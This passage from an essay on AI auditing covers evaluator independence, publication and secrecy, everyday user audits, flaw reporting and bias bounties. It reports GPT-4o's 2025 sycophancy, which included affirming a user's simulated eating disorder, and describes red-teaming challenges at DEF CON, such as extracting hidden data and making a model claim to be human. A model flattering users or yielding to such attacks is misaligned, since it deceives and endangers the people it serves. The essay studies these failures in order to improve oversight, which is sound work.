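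| What follows a bad result | Publication | The company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation | 6% of yearly worldwide turnover |

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act bars auditors who sold it certain other services in the previous year, fees that depend on the result, and terms of more than ten years in a row. An auditor who hopes to be kept on for those ten years still has a reason to please the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* cites scholars who worry about "audit capture", in which platforms use their market power to influence the auditors. The danger is greater when there are only a few customers, because an auditor who offends a large platform may lose a good part of the market, while one who loses a New York employer can find another.

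Platform auditors also lack an agreed standard for judging whether a platform has done enough. The Act requires a platform to assess the systemic risks it creates, such as harm to elections or to children, and to take reasonable steps against them. An auditor can check fairly easily that the company wrote an assessment, but two competent auditors could look at the same recommendation algorithm and disagree about whether the steps were reasonable. An auditor who had to decide whether an AI developer's safeguards against biological weapons were adequate would have much the same problem, and less experience to draw on.

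Under the Digital Services Act, independent researchers who pass a vetting process can request data from platforms to study systemic risks. This provides a check on the official auditors that most frontier rules lack. If a platform's auditor finds no problem and a university team does, regulators have a reason to look at both findings. *Addressing the regulatory gap* criticises the AI Act, which relies heavily on companies' assessments of themselves, for giving researchers and civil society no comparable right to study AI models. It proposes that the law open data and models to outside researchers, at least for high-risk systems. For frontier models, that access would need some of the security arrangements that embedded evaluators work under, but the developer would no longer be the only one deciding who gets it.

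## Publishing findings or withholding them

An auditor with plenty of access may still not be free to publish her findings. Bias auditors have generally wanted to publish their results and name the company, and the best evidence that this works comes from two audits of face-analysis software. Frontier evaluators have a stronger reason for secrecy, because some of their findings could help an attacker.

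### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They found that about 80% of the people in one existing set of test photographs and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well on either set. They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they had many women in parliament and differed widely in typical skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped as lighter or darker.

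In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. Overall, the products got between 6.3% and 12.1% of the faces wrong. For lighter-skinned men, no product had an error rate above 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women the rates ran from 20.8% to 34.7%. (By the definition in the paper, this is the share of "woman" labels that were wrong. The other figures only add up if it is the share of women whom the software took for men.)

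To check whether the African portraits were simply worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African ones alone, which had about the same resolution as the European ones and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman in that group correctly but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, six months after the first results came out. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit hadn't named. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

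| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM's product now mislabelled 46 of the 271 darker-skinned women in the benchmark, down from about 94. Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, told Congress that the named companies still did worst on women of colour. She added that even a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when companies use the software on millions of faces.

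### Did naming the companies help?

Publicly naming the companies probably did lead them to reduce their error rates, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't prove it. In 2018 those two had error rates much like those of the named companies a year earlier, as you would expect if naming had made the difference. But Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they couldn't tell whether those two had improved as well.

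Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the companies they named at random. They picked Microsoft and IBM partly because both had invested heavily in AI and had large market shares, and such companies might have fixed their products sooner anyway. The comparison also covers only five companies. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so even if the choice had been random and naming had no effect, the three named companies would have had a one in ten chance of coming out best.

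Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, so it is hard to separate the effect of the private warning from the effect of the publicity. Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, said he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). A private warning might have been enough for IBM, though a company may answer faster when it knows a paper is coming. The benchmark was also available online, so a company could have trained its software on its portraits.

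A better test would resemble the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Researchers could audit 20 companies, publicly name ten chosen at random, and later retest all 20 on new photographs. The existing evidence better supports the more modest claim that companies could fix much of the problem within months once someone had measured it.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon attacked the follow-up as soon as it came out, in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, made these objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*:

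- Guessing a person's sex is facial analysis. Police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person and relies on different technology and training data.
- The researchers hadn't said how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer. Amazon recommends that police use only matches with at least 99% confidence.
- They had tested an old version, and Amazon had made significant improvements in November.
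- Amazon had tested the new version on 12,000 photographs, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and had found no significant difference in accuracy.

Wood was right that counting how often software mistakes women for men doesn't measure how often facial recognition would match a woman to the wrong mugshot. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that about two dozen researchers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, replied in an open letter. They argued that facial analysis and facial recognition are closely related, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. That is a good reason to test the recognition software too, but no one can tell from it what the test would find.

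The objection about confidence was weaker, because at least one police customer wasn't following Amazon's advice. A sheriff's office in Oregon said it didn't set or use a confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used matches only as leads. Buolamwini pointed out that software can be confident and wrong, and that some customers keep using old versions.

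Buolamwini also complained that Amazon had disclosed too little about its test photographs for anyone to assess the result. She and Gebru had sorted faces by skin type because one ethnic group can include a wide range of skin tones, so sorting by ethnic group could hide the problem she had found.

The dispute over versions is awkward for both sides. If Amazon did improve its product in November 2018, it did so two months before Raji and Buolamwini publicly named the company, and the public first read about the flaw after Amazon had replaced that version. A private warning may have contributed to the improvement, since O'Brien reports that Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. The embarrassment of Amazon's competitors or ordinary development may also have contributed. But readers could weigh these points only because Raji and Buolamwini published their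 results and named the company instead of reporting to Amazon in private.

### The argument for secrecy

The error rates in *Gender Shades* could embarrass a company, but they could hardly help anyone commit a crime. Some findings about frontier models could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The argument for withholding such findings goes like this:

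1. Some findings would help an attacker, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent.
2. Nobody can take back a finding after publishing it.
3. The developer may need more time to fix the problem than an attacker needs to exploit it.
4. Attackers are unlikely to discover the problem themselves before the developer fixes it.
5. So evaluators should withhold these findings at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

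The longer a repair takes, the less safe it is to assume that attackers won't find the problem themselves. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that some attacker discovers it. Over three months the chance is 27% (1 − 0.9^3), so secrecy would probably protect the public until a quick repair was ready. Over two years it is 92% (1 − 0.9^24), and by then attackers would probably have known about the problem for a long time while customers still didn't.

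The argument also justifies less secrecy than developers often want. An evaluator can withhold the method, the evidence, the conclusion, or the fact that she has withheld anything. In the nerve agent case, these would be:

| What she withholds | Example | Value to an attacker | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The wording of the prompt | High | They can't repeat the test |
| Evidence | The model's answers, including the instructions | High | They can't check whether the conclusion follows |
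| Conclusion | "A determined customer could get past the filters in an hour" | Low, though it suggests where to try | They don't know about the danger |
| The fact of withholding | "We left out the prompt and the answers" | Very low | They take a partial report for a complete one |

Keeping the method secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

Even a note about an omission can occasionally reveal a finding. If an evaluator leaves out her prompts only when they worked, an attacker who reads that they are missing from the chapter on biological weapons can infer that the model is worth trying. She can avoid this by leaving the prompts out of every chapter on weapons, whatever she found.

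Protecting trade secrets from competitors is a separate issue. It can justify leaving out details of how a model works, but customers can learn that a model is dangerous without learning how to build one. The two kinds of information sometimes overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

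### Editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that evaluators should control their own conclusions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Both companies reportedly sought strict control over publication in private talks that were still going on in early October. By October 8, Anthropic's position with some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person familiar with the matter.

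OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI can still remove some of the evidence and method, but if it keeps its word, readers will at least know that something is missing.

Anthropic says the evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models work and the two sides establish a relationship.

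Anthropic's concern about inexperience is reasonable, since a new evaluator may not realise that some detail would help an attacker or a competitor. But the right to redact that detail would be enough to address this. A company with the right to approve a report can also block it because it dislikes the conclusion. New evaluators are probably the least able to resist, because they haven't yet built the relationship they need to be invited back. An evaluator that spends its first year getting reports approved may learn which conclusions get approved easily, and keep writing that way after it no longer needs approval.

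A company whose only right is to redact an evaluator's report can still remove the conclusion if the contract defines confidential information broadly. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" means anything the company hasn't made public, it covers the sentence "The filters failed in a third of our attempts". A better contract would list the kinds of detail the company may remove and explicitly exclude the conclusion.

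The companies have also discussed protections that don't give them a say in the report or directly restrict its publication. Their employees could watch embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, an engineer may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening.

### Sixty-one pages and a summary

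METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, one researcher from each organization worked under escort, using OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on October 22. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations.

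Most of this secrecy was reasonable. The review covered the security of systems OpenAI was still using, so the full report could well have helped an intruder. A summary can also give the public the main conclusions without revealing the method.

The rule about redactions is much harder to defend. If METR and Redwood had noted that OpenAI removed two paragraphs, an attacker would have learned nothing useful about their contents. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed a security detail, a criticism or nothing at all. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood mark important redactions in the report on the Hugging Face breach.

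METR and Redwood disclosed the terms, so readers know to be careful, and said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Disclosing the terms is better than silence, but a note showing where something was left out would be more useful than a general warning that something may be missing.

As a compromise, a regulator or an oversight board could read all 61 pages in confidence and say publicly whether the summary was fair. Readers would have to trust the regulator or board, but they wouldn't have to rely on a text the company had been able to cut.

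### Government reviews

The US government could play that part, but in 2026 it was becoming more secretive itself. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing unit for AI, to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported this, relying on a *Wall Street Journal* story with unnamed sources. The Center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The White House didn't explain the reported pause. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda.

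The reported reason for the pause on public reports was concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify removing methods and evidence from some reports. But pausing all public reports also withholds conclusions that wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack, including favourable ones. It also makes audit-washing easier, because a developer can announce that the government has tested its model and nobody outside can check what the testers concluded.

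In early August, the White House also planned not to publish its new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Only companies in the process would see the details. Axios expected the framework to set the terms on which the government could see a model up to 30 days before release, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure.

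Under the executive order, the tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities are classified. That is fairly easy to defend, because a detailed test of hacking skill could reveal methods of attack, and a developer could train a model to pass it. But publishing the rules about who signs a nondisclosure agreement wouldn't help a hacker much. Publishing the criteria for coverage could let a developer build a model that narrowly escapes review, but the review is voluntary, so the developer could simply decline it. The government could have put the sensitive parts in a classified annex and published the rest.

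Secrecy could also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms the government hadn't briefed might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Even if every developer volunteered, the public would have trouble interpreting the results without knowing the standard for passing.

### Deadlines

Computer security researchers have argued about publication for decades, and their usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. Without a deadline, a vendor could keep asking for more time and never fix the flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that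 users can install the patch.

In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing the affected vendor and product, and when the deadline expires, about a week after it reports a flaw. The announcement omits technical details, so it gives attackers little help, but it lets customers know that a problem exists so they can ask the vendor about it. An evaluator of frontier models could do the same after reporting a weakness in a developer's safeguards.

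A fixed deadline suits a flaw that the vendor can patch. The patch removes the flaw and leaves the product working, so details published after the deadline mainly endanger people who haven't updated. Someone else is also fairly unlikely to discover the flaw independently within 90 days.

Publishing a method for eliciting a dangerous capability may be as harmful after 90 days as on the first day. If a model can help somebody grow a dangerous virus, the developer can add filters, but the knowledge stays in the weights and another attacker may get past the filters. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. A prompt that works on one developer's model may also work on others, so the evaluator would have to warn several companies, and all of them would have to fix the problem. Some of the best defences, such as checking who orders DNA, have to be built by other organisations.

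However, 90 days can be too long to wait before publishing the conclusion. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. A warning published three months after a test could therefore be about a model the developer has already replaced, much as Amazon said of the version tested in the 2018 audit.

An evaluator needs separate deadlines for publishing her conclusion and for publishing her method and evidence. She could publish the conclusion, with a note of what she has left out, on a date agreed before the test, preferably before the model's release. The method and evidence could stay secret until someone other than the developer had confirmed that the safeguards worked. Because a developer would often be content to delay that confirmation indefinitely, an independent body should review the secrecy about every six months, and the developer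 should have to justify extending it.

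## Harms that users find after release

Users who notice something wrong with a product can post about it within minutes, whereas an evaluator may keep a finding secret for months. Other users may then try to reproduce the problem and work out its cause. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 such cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* and named the practice. In an everyday audit, people, often working together, discover and investigate a harmful behaviour while using a system normally. Some are experts, such as Buolamwini, who began the work that led to *Gender Shades* after face-analysis software failed to detect her face. Many have no relevant training and start from a suspicion rather than a stated standard.

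### From suspicion to repair

Shen and colleagues describe four stages, though some everyday audits stop early or move back and forth between them:

- Initiation: somebody comes across a worrying result, usually by accident.
- Awareness raising: she tells other users, who pass it on.
- Hypothesising and testing: users suggest explanations and try them out.
- Remediation: the company changes the system, or at least the public learns about the problem.

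The attention an everyday audit gets depends on more than its evidence. Booking.com users who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They were right, but they could communicate only through their hotel reviews, and the discovery got little publicity. The site eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Small businesses suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They had a discussion forum, and their livelihoods were at stake. Shen and colleagues count almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias and the lawsuits failed.

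### Twitter's image cropping

In September 2020 a researcher posted a picture on Twitter to show that Zoom's software had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face on a video call. Twitter's preview of the picture showed only the researcher, who was white.

Twitter made these previews automatically. A model gave each point in a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there, and the program cropped around the highest-scoring point. When the researcher swapped the left and right sides of his picture and posted it again, the preview still left out his colleague.

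Another user put photos of the US senator Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the color of their ties, red for McConnell and blue for Obama, might explain the result, so users swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Users also tried different backgrounds, skin tones, cartoon characters and dogs. A team leader from Twitter told them that the software didn't use facial recognition.

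Swapping the sides and swapping the ties were sensible controls, but a few pairs of people can't show a general bias. Shen and colleagues distinguish between harms that a single example can establish and harms that need a comparison. When Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas, one example was enough because the program should never do that. A cropping program sometimes has to leave somebody out, so users can detect bias only from a pattern across many pictures. Users may also have posted only the most striking results.

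One user ran a more careful test with 92 pairs of lighter- and darker-skinned faces. Even this test could have missed a moderate bias, because in only 92 trials a fair program could easily choose one group between 40% and 60% of the time.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who all worked at Twitter, ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also recorded each person's gender and ethnic group. They put two photographs side by side and recorded which one contained the point with the highest saliency score. They did this 10,000 times for each pairing of Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

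The model somewhat favoured white people over Black people, as users had suspected. It favoured women over men more strongly, which hadn't been the users' main complaint. It chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5% of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The rate for Black men was 0.57 times the rate for white women, which would fail the four-fifths rule in hiring.

The user's 92-pair test had found the opposite preference, for Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest that contrast could explain this. The user had put the faces on a white background, while most of the celebrities' photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photograph separately, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They call the contrast explanation speculative and say that it wouldn't excuse the result.

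They also checked a complaint that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. In 100 photographs of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, and in those the model had picked out something like a badge or the number on a sports shirt. A sample of 100 can't rule out a rarer problem, though.

Yee and colleagues published their code so that outsiders could repeat this first-party audit. They recommended dropping the saliency crop, arguing that people should be able to decide how they appear in their own pictures and that measuring bias more precisely wouldn't resolve this. In 2021 Twitter began showing most single photographs in full on its phone apps. That year it also ran a bounty contest for finding bias in the old cropping model.

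### Why users caught it

Twitter said it had tested the cropping software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think the tests missed the problem because users posted pictures in ways the company hadn't anticipated. The picture that started the audit, for example, was a screenshot of two people on a video call.

Testers may also not know what to look for. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months reducing racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches, a mistake that a Muslim or Jewish user would spot immediately.

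But users also need some luck. The researcher who noticed Twitter's cropping was already posting about racial bias in Zoom. In January 2019, another user had pointed out that Twitter cropped the heads off two women but not two men in a photograph of AI researchers. Very few people joined in, and little happened.

### Seventeen auditors without technical training

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to help users audit algorithms more systematically by building a tool called IndieLabel. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, people used it to audit Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic online comments are.

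A user would normally have to label thousands of comments to show where such a program goes wrong. With IndieLabel, she labels a few and the tool predicts her labels for the rest. It bases these predictions on individual people's ratings in the program's training data, much as a film site predicts what you will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. IndieLabel then shows her the topics where her predicted labels differ most from the program's scores, and helps her write a report.

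Seventeen people without technical training audited a content moderation program. They found some of the problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. For example, the program missed veiled hate speech, and it flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed.

These results are encouraging, but most of the labels in such an audit are guesses about what the user thinks. The guesses are probably least accurate for users whose views few of the original raters shared, and those users may have the most to add. The method also depends on individual ratings from the training data, which a frontier developer may not want to release. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system for language models that relies more on users. It collects their real conversations, what they were trying to do, and how well they thought it went.

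### The flattery of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans (VentureBeat, 2025). Some tested it, as Twitter's users had tested the cropping. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them.

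By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying users did.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem in different ways:

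- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release looked mostly for harm by malicious users.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results elsewhere.

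Testing whether users like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people often like being flattered. Everyday audits have a similar weakness, since users who believed ChatGPT when it endorsed their delusions had no reason to complain. OpenAI depended on more sceptical users to notice the problem.

OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good. It would let volunteers try some updates early and explain the known limitations of each update. Outsiders can read the explanations and test new models for sycophancy, but they can't easily see whether the company blocks a release. OpenAI's later cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over the model's honesty with users, suggests that the company took at least some of these commitments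 seriously.

### Which harms users can catch

Everyday audits work best when the person using the system can see the harm, the harm happens often enough for other people to find it too, and the company can undo it before it does lasting damage.

A popular chatbot has so many users that even fairly rare behaviour can meet the second condition. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur 5,000 times a week. An evaluator could easily miss something so rare. The 5,000 users would still have to recognise the problem and find one another.

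| Harm | Can the user see it? | Does it recur? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cropping | Yes, in the preview | Yes | Mostly, by changing the preview |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Often, but perhaps not if she believes it | Yes | It can withdraw the update, but not advice that people have already followed |
| Misuse by a skilled attacker | Yes, but the user is the attacker | Possibly not, since one success may be enough | Often not |
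| Misconduct inside a developer | Rarely | Possibly | Sometimes, if anyone finds out in time |

An attacker who gets a model to help him has good reason to keep quiet. His victims may see the damage without knowing which model he used. Other users may find the same way past the safeguards and post it on social media, which could lead the developer to fix it. But the post could also teach the method to other attackers.

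Misconduct inside a developer is even harder for users to discover. If managers ignored a failed test before releasing a model, customers would see only the product, and they would see nothing if the model was never released. Employees who use unreleased models can do something like an everyday audit, but they depend on the company for their jobs.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It plans to publish such reports regularly (Global News, 2026, *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*). Outsiders can learn from the reports about events they couldn't have seen for themselves. But OpenAI writes them, and they cover what its models did, so they are unlikely to expose a manager who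 broke the company's rules.

### Where to report a flaw

A user who finds a real problem may not know whom to tell. Longpre told Stanford HAI that in 2025 people either emailed the developer privately or complained on social media, and that neither ensured a repair. That March, Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system, which Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises. Evaluators would follow a checklist and send standard reports. Developers would offer rewards and protect researchers who acted in good faith, as under a safe harbour. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company it affected.

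Several reporting channels operated in 2026, but they didn't work well together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three channels allowed anonymous reports.

OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty pays for consistently reproducible flaws that an attacker could use to cause material harm, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. GPT-4o's flattery might well not have qualified, because it hurt people without any attacker, though OpenAI says it may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm.

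FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, comes closest so far to what they proposed in 2025. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A user can file a report by answering as few as six questions. The site suggests where to send it, and the user can send it to several places at once, such as developers, incident databases and CERT, which coordinates repairs of software flaws. El Colombiano's *Aquí podrá reportar los errores y daños causados por ChatGPT* covered the launch in July 2026.

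Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also say it doesn't format reports for regulators. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* adds that FLARE-AI will have to filter out irrelevant reports and win support from organisations with enough authority to confirm the real ones.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so that users keep control over them. If 200 people report the same behaviour only to the developer, the developer may be the only one who knows that it keeps happening. According to El Destape, a bill in the United States would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write rules for reporting flaws and keep a central database. Outsiders could then look for patterns too, if the institute let them see the reports.

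## Bias bounties and public red-teaming events

Everyday audits depend on somebody happening to notice a problem, but a company can also pay outsiders to look for problems. A bias bounty is a contest or standing offer that rewards people for showing that a system behaves in a biased or harmful way. The idea comes from computer security, where hundreds of organisations, including Google and the US Department of Defense, pay hackers to report flaws in their software.

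### How a bounty works

The sponsor of a bounty chooses a target, sets rules about who may enter and what they may do, decides how to score entries, and offers a prize. The sponsor should also say what it will do about the problems people find.

Most of this is simple with an ordinary software flaw. Suppose a hacker finds that she can read other customers' messages by changing a number in a web address. The company's engineers repeat her steps and see somebody else's messages. They pay her and correct the code, and by the next day her steps no longer work.

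With bias, people may not even agree that there is a flaw. At a public event in 2023, one entrant got a chatbot to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the judges disagreed about whether this counted as a flaw. Some thought the answer was only about the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, thought it ranked people.

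Repairs are also harder. To get more varied pictures of doctors, developers of image generators have added words such as "female" or "Black" to users' prompts. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) links this strategy to the multiracial Nazi-era soldiers that Google's Gemini produced. It draws on interviews with 26 people involved in red-teaming AI models, one of whom said that such problems have no definitive patch.

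Many bounties don't require the company to fix anything. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (2022), Kenway and colleagues at the Algorithmic Justice League found that the companies paying for bounties typically had the right not to disclose the findings. A company could therefore buy a report, keep it secret and fix nothing. Kenway and colleagues recommended guaranteeing some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022).

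### Twitter's contest

In the summer of 2021, Twitter held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Users had complained about its image cropping, and its own researchers had confirmed some bias. Chowdhury, who then led the company's machine learning ethics team, had thought of the contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Her team had only a few weeks to prepare the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021).

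Twitter gave entrants the cropping model and its code. Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, could enter between July 30 and August 6, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). One of the four judges, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security.

The scoring rubric was the hardest part to design, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. It had to be specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms that nobody at Twitter had thought of. Different types of harm earned different points. The score also reflected how much damage the harm did and how many users it affected, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Judges marked both the code and the entrant's argument for why the problem mattered.

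Twitter had to decide in advance how bad it was to stereotype a group compared with, say, leaving it out of pictures. Another company could reasonably have chosen different weights and picked a different winner. Security bounties also rank flaws by severity, but few people dispute that letting strangers read private messages is a flaw.

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He generated realistic faces with different features by computer, then compared how strongly the cropping model favoured each. The model favoured faces that looked slim, young, smooth-skinned and stereotypically feminine, with light or warm skin, according to The Next Web (2021).

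This is the same method as the old housing tests, with generated faces in place of human testers. It gave Kulynych more control than Twitter's researchers had with celebrity photographs. But a program that generates faces can change several features at once. If it brightens the whole picture when it lightens the skin, the model may be responding to the brightness rather than the skin tone.

Tech Wire Asia's *Twitter wants to exterminate AI biases in a “bug bounty” program* (2021) lists the prizes, which came to $7,000:

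| Award | Prize | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First place | $3,500 | The model preferred faces that fit stereotypes of beauty |
| Second place | $1,000 | It rarely picked people with white hair out of a group |
| Third place | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Users could avoid the crop by adding padding around a picture |

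Twitter learned a lot for such a small sum. Its own study had looked only at race and sex, while entrants also examined age, disability, religion and language. Several entrants reported similar harms, which makes those findings more credible.

The contest's effect on the product is less clear. Twitter said it would use the rubric in its internal risk assessments. But it had begun to drop the automatic crop in May, before the contest, and in September it said it was still retiring the cropping model. Kayser-Bril argued in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the programme mostly revealed how powerless regulators were. He had a point, since Twitter had volunteered to open a model it was already phasing out, and was free to ignore the results. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off Chowdhury and most of her team.

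### Eight companies' models at DEF CON

In August 2023, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit Chowdhury had co-founded, organised a much larger event at DEF CON with SeedAI and AI Village. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied language models. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 community college students and others from groups that technology companies often overlook. Each entrant had 50 minutes on one of 156 laptops, and the organisers didn't tell entrants which company had made which model.

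The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges. Entrants could try to make a model get a sum wrong, reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a place, claim to be human, or do something harmful in another language that it wouldn't do in English. Entrants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

Entrants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them. Graders accepted 2,702 of those submissions, or 42.3%, although the slides give 45.39%. The table combines the slides' counts of conversations with acceptance rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses*.

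| Challenge | Conversations | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mistake in mathematics | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Invent or misstate a law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority group inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Entrants submitted only the conversations they thought they had won, so a rate of 76% doesn't mean that the chatbots got three quarters of their sums wrong. Across all the challenges, about 15% of conversations led to an accepted submission, and in all of them entrants were trying to make the model fail.

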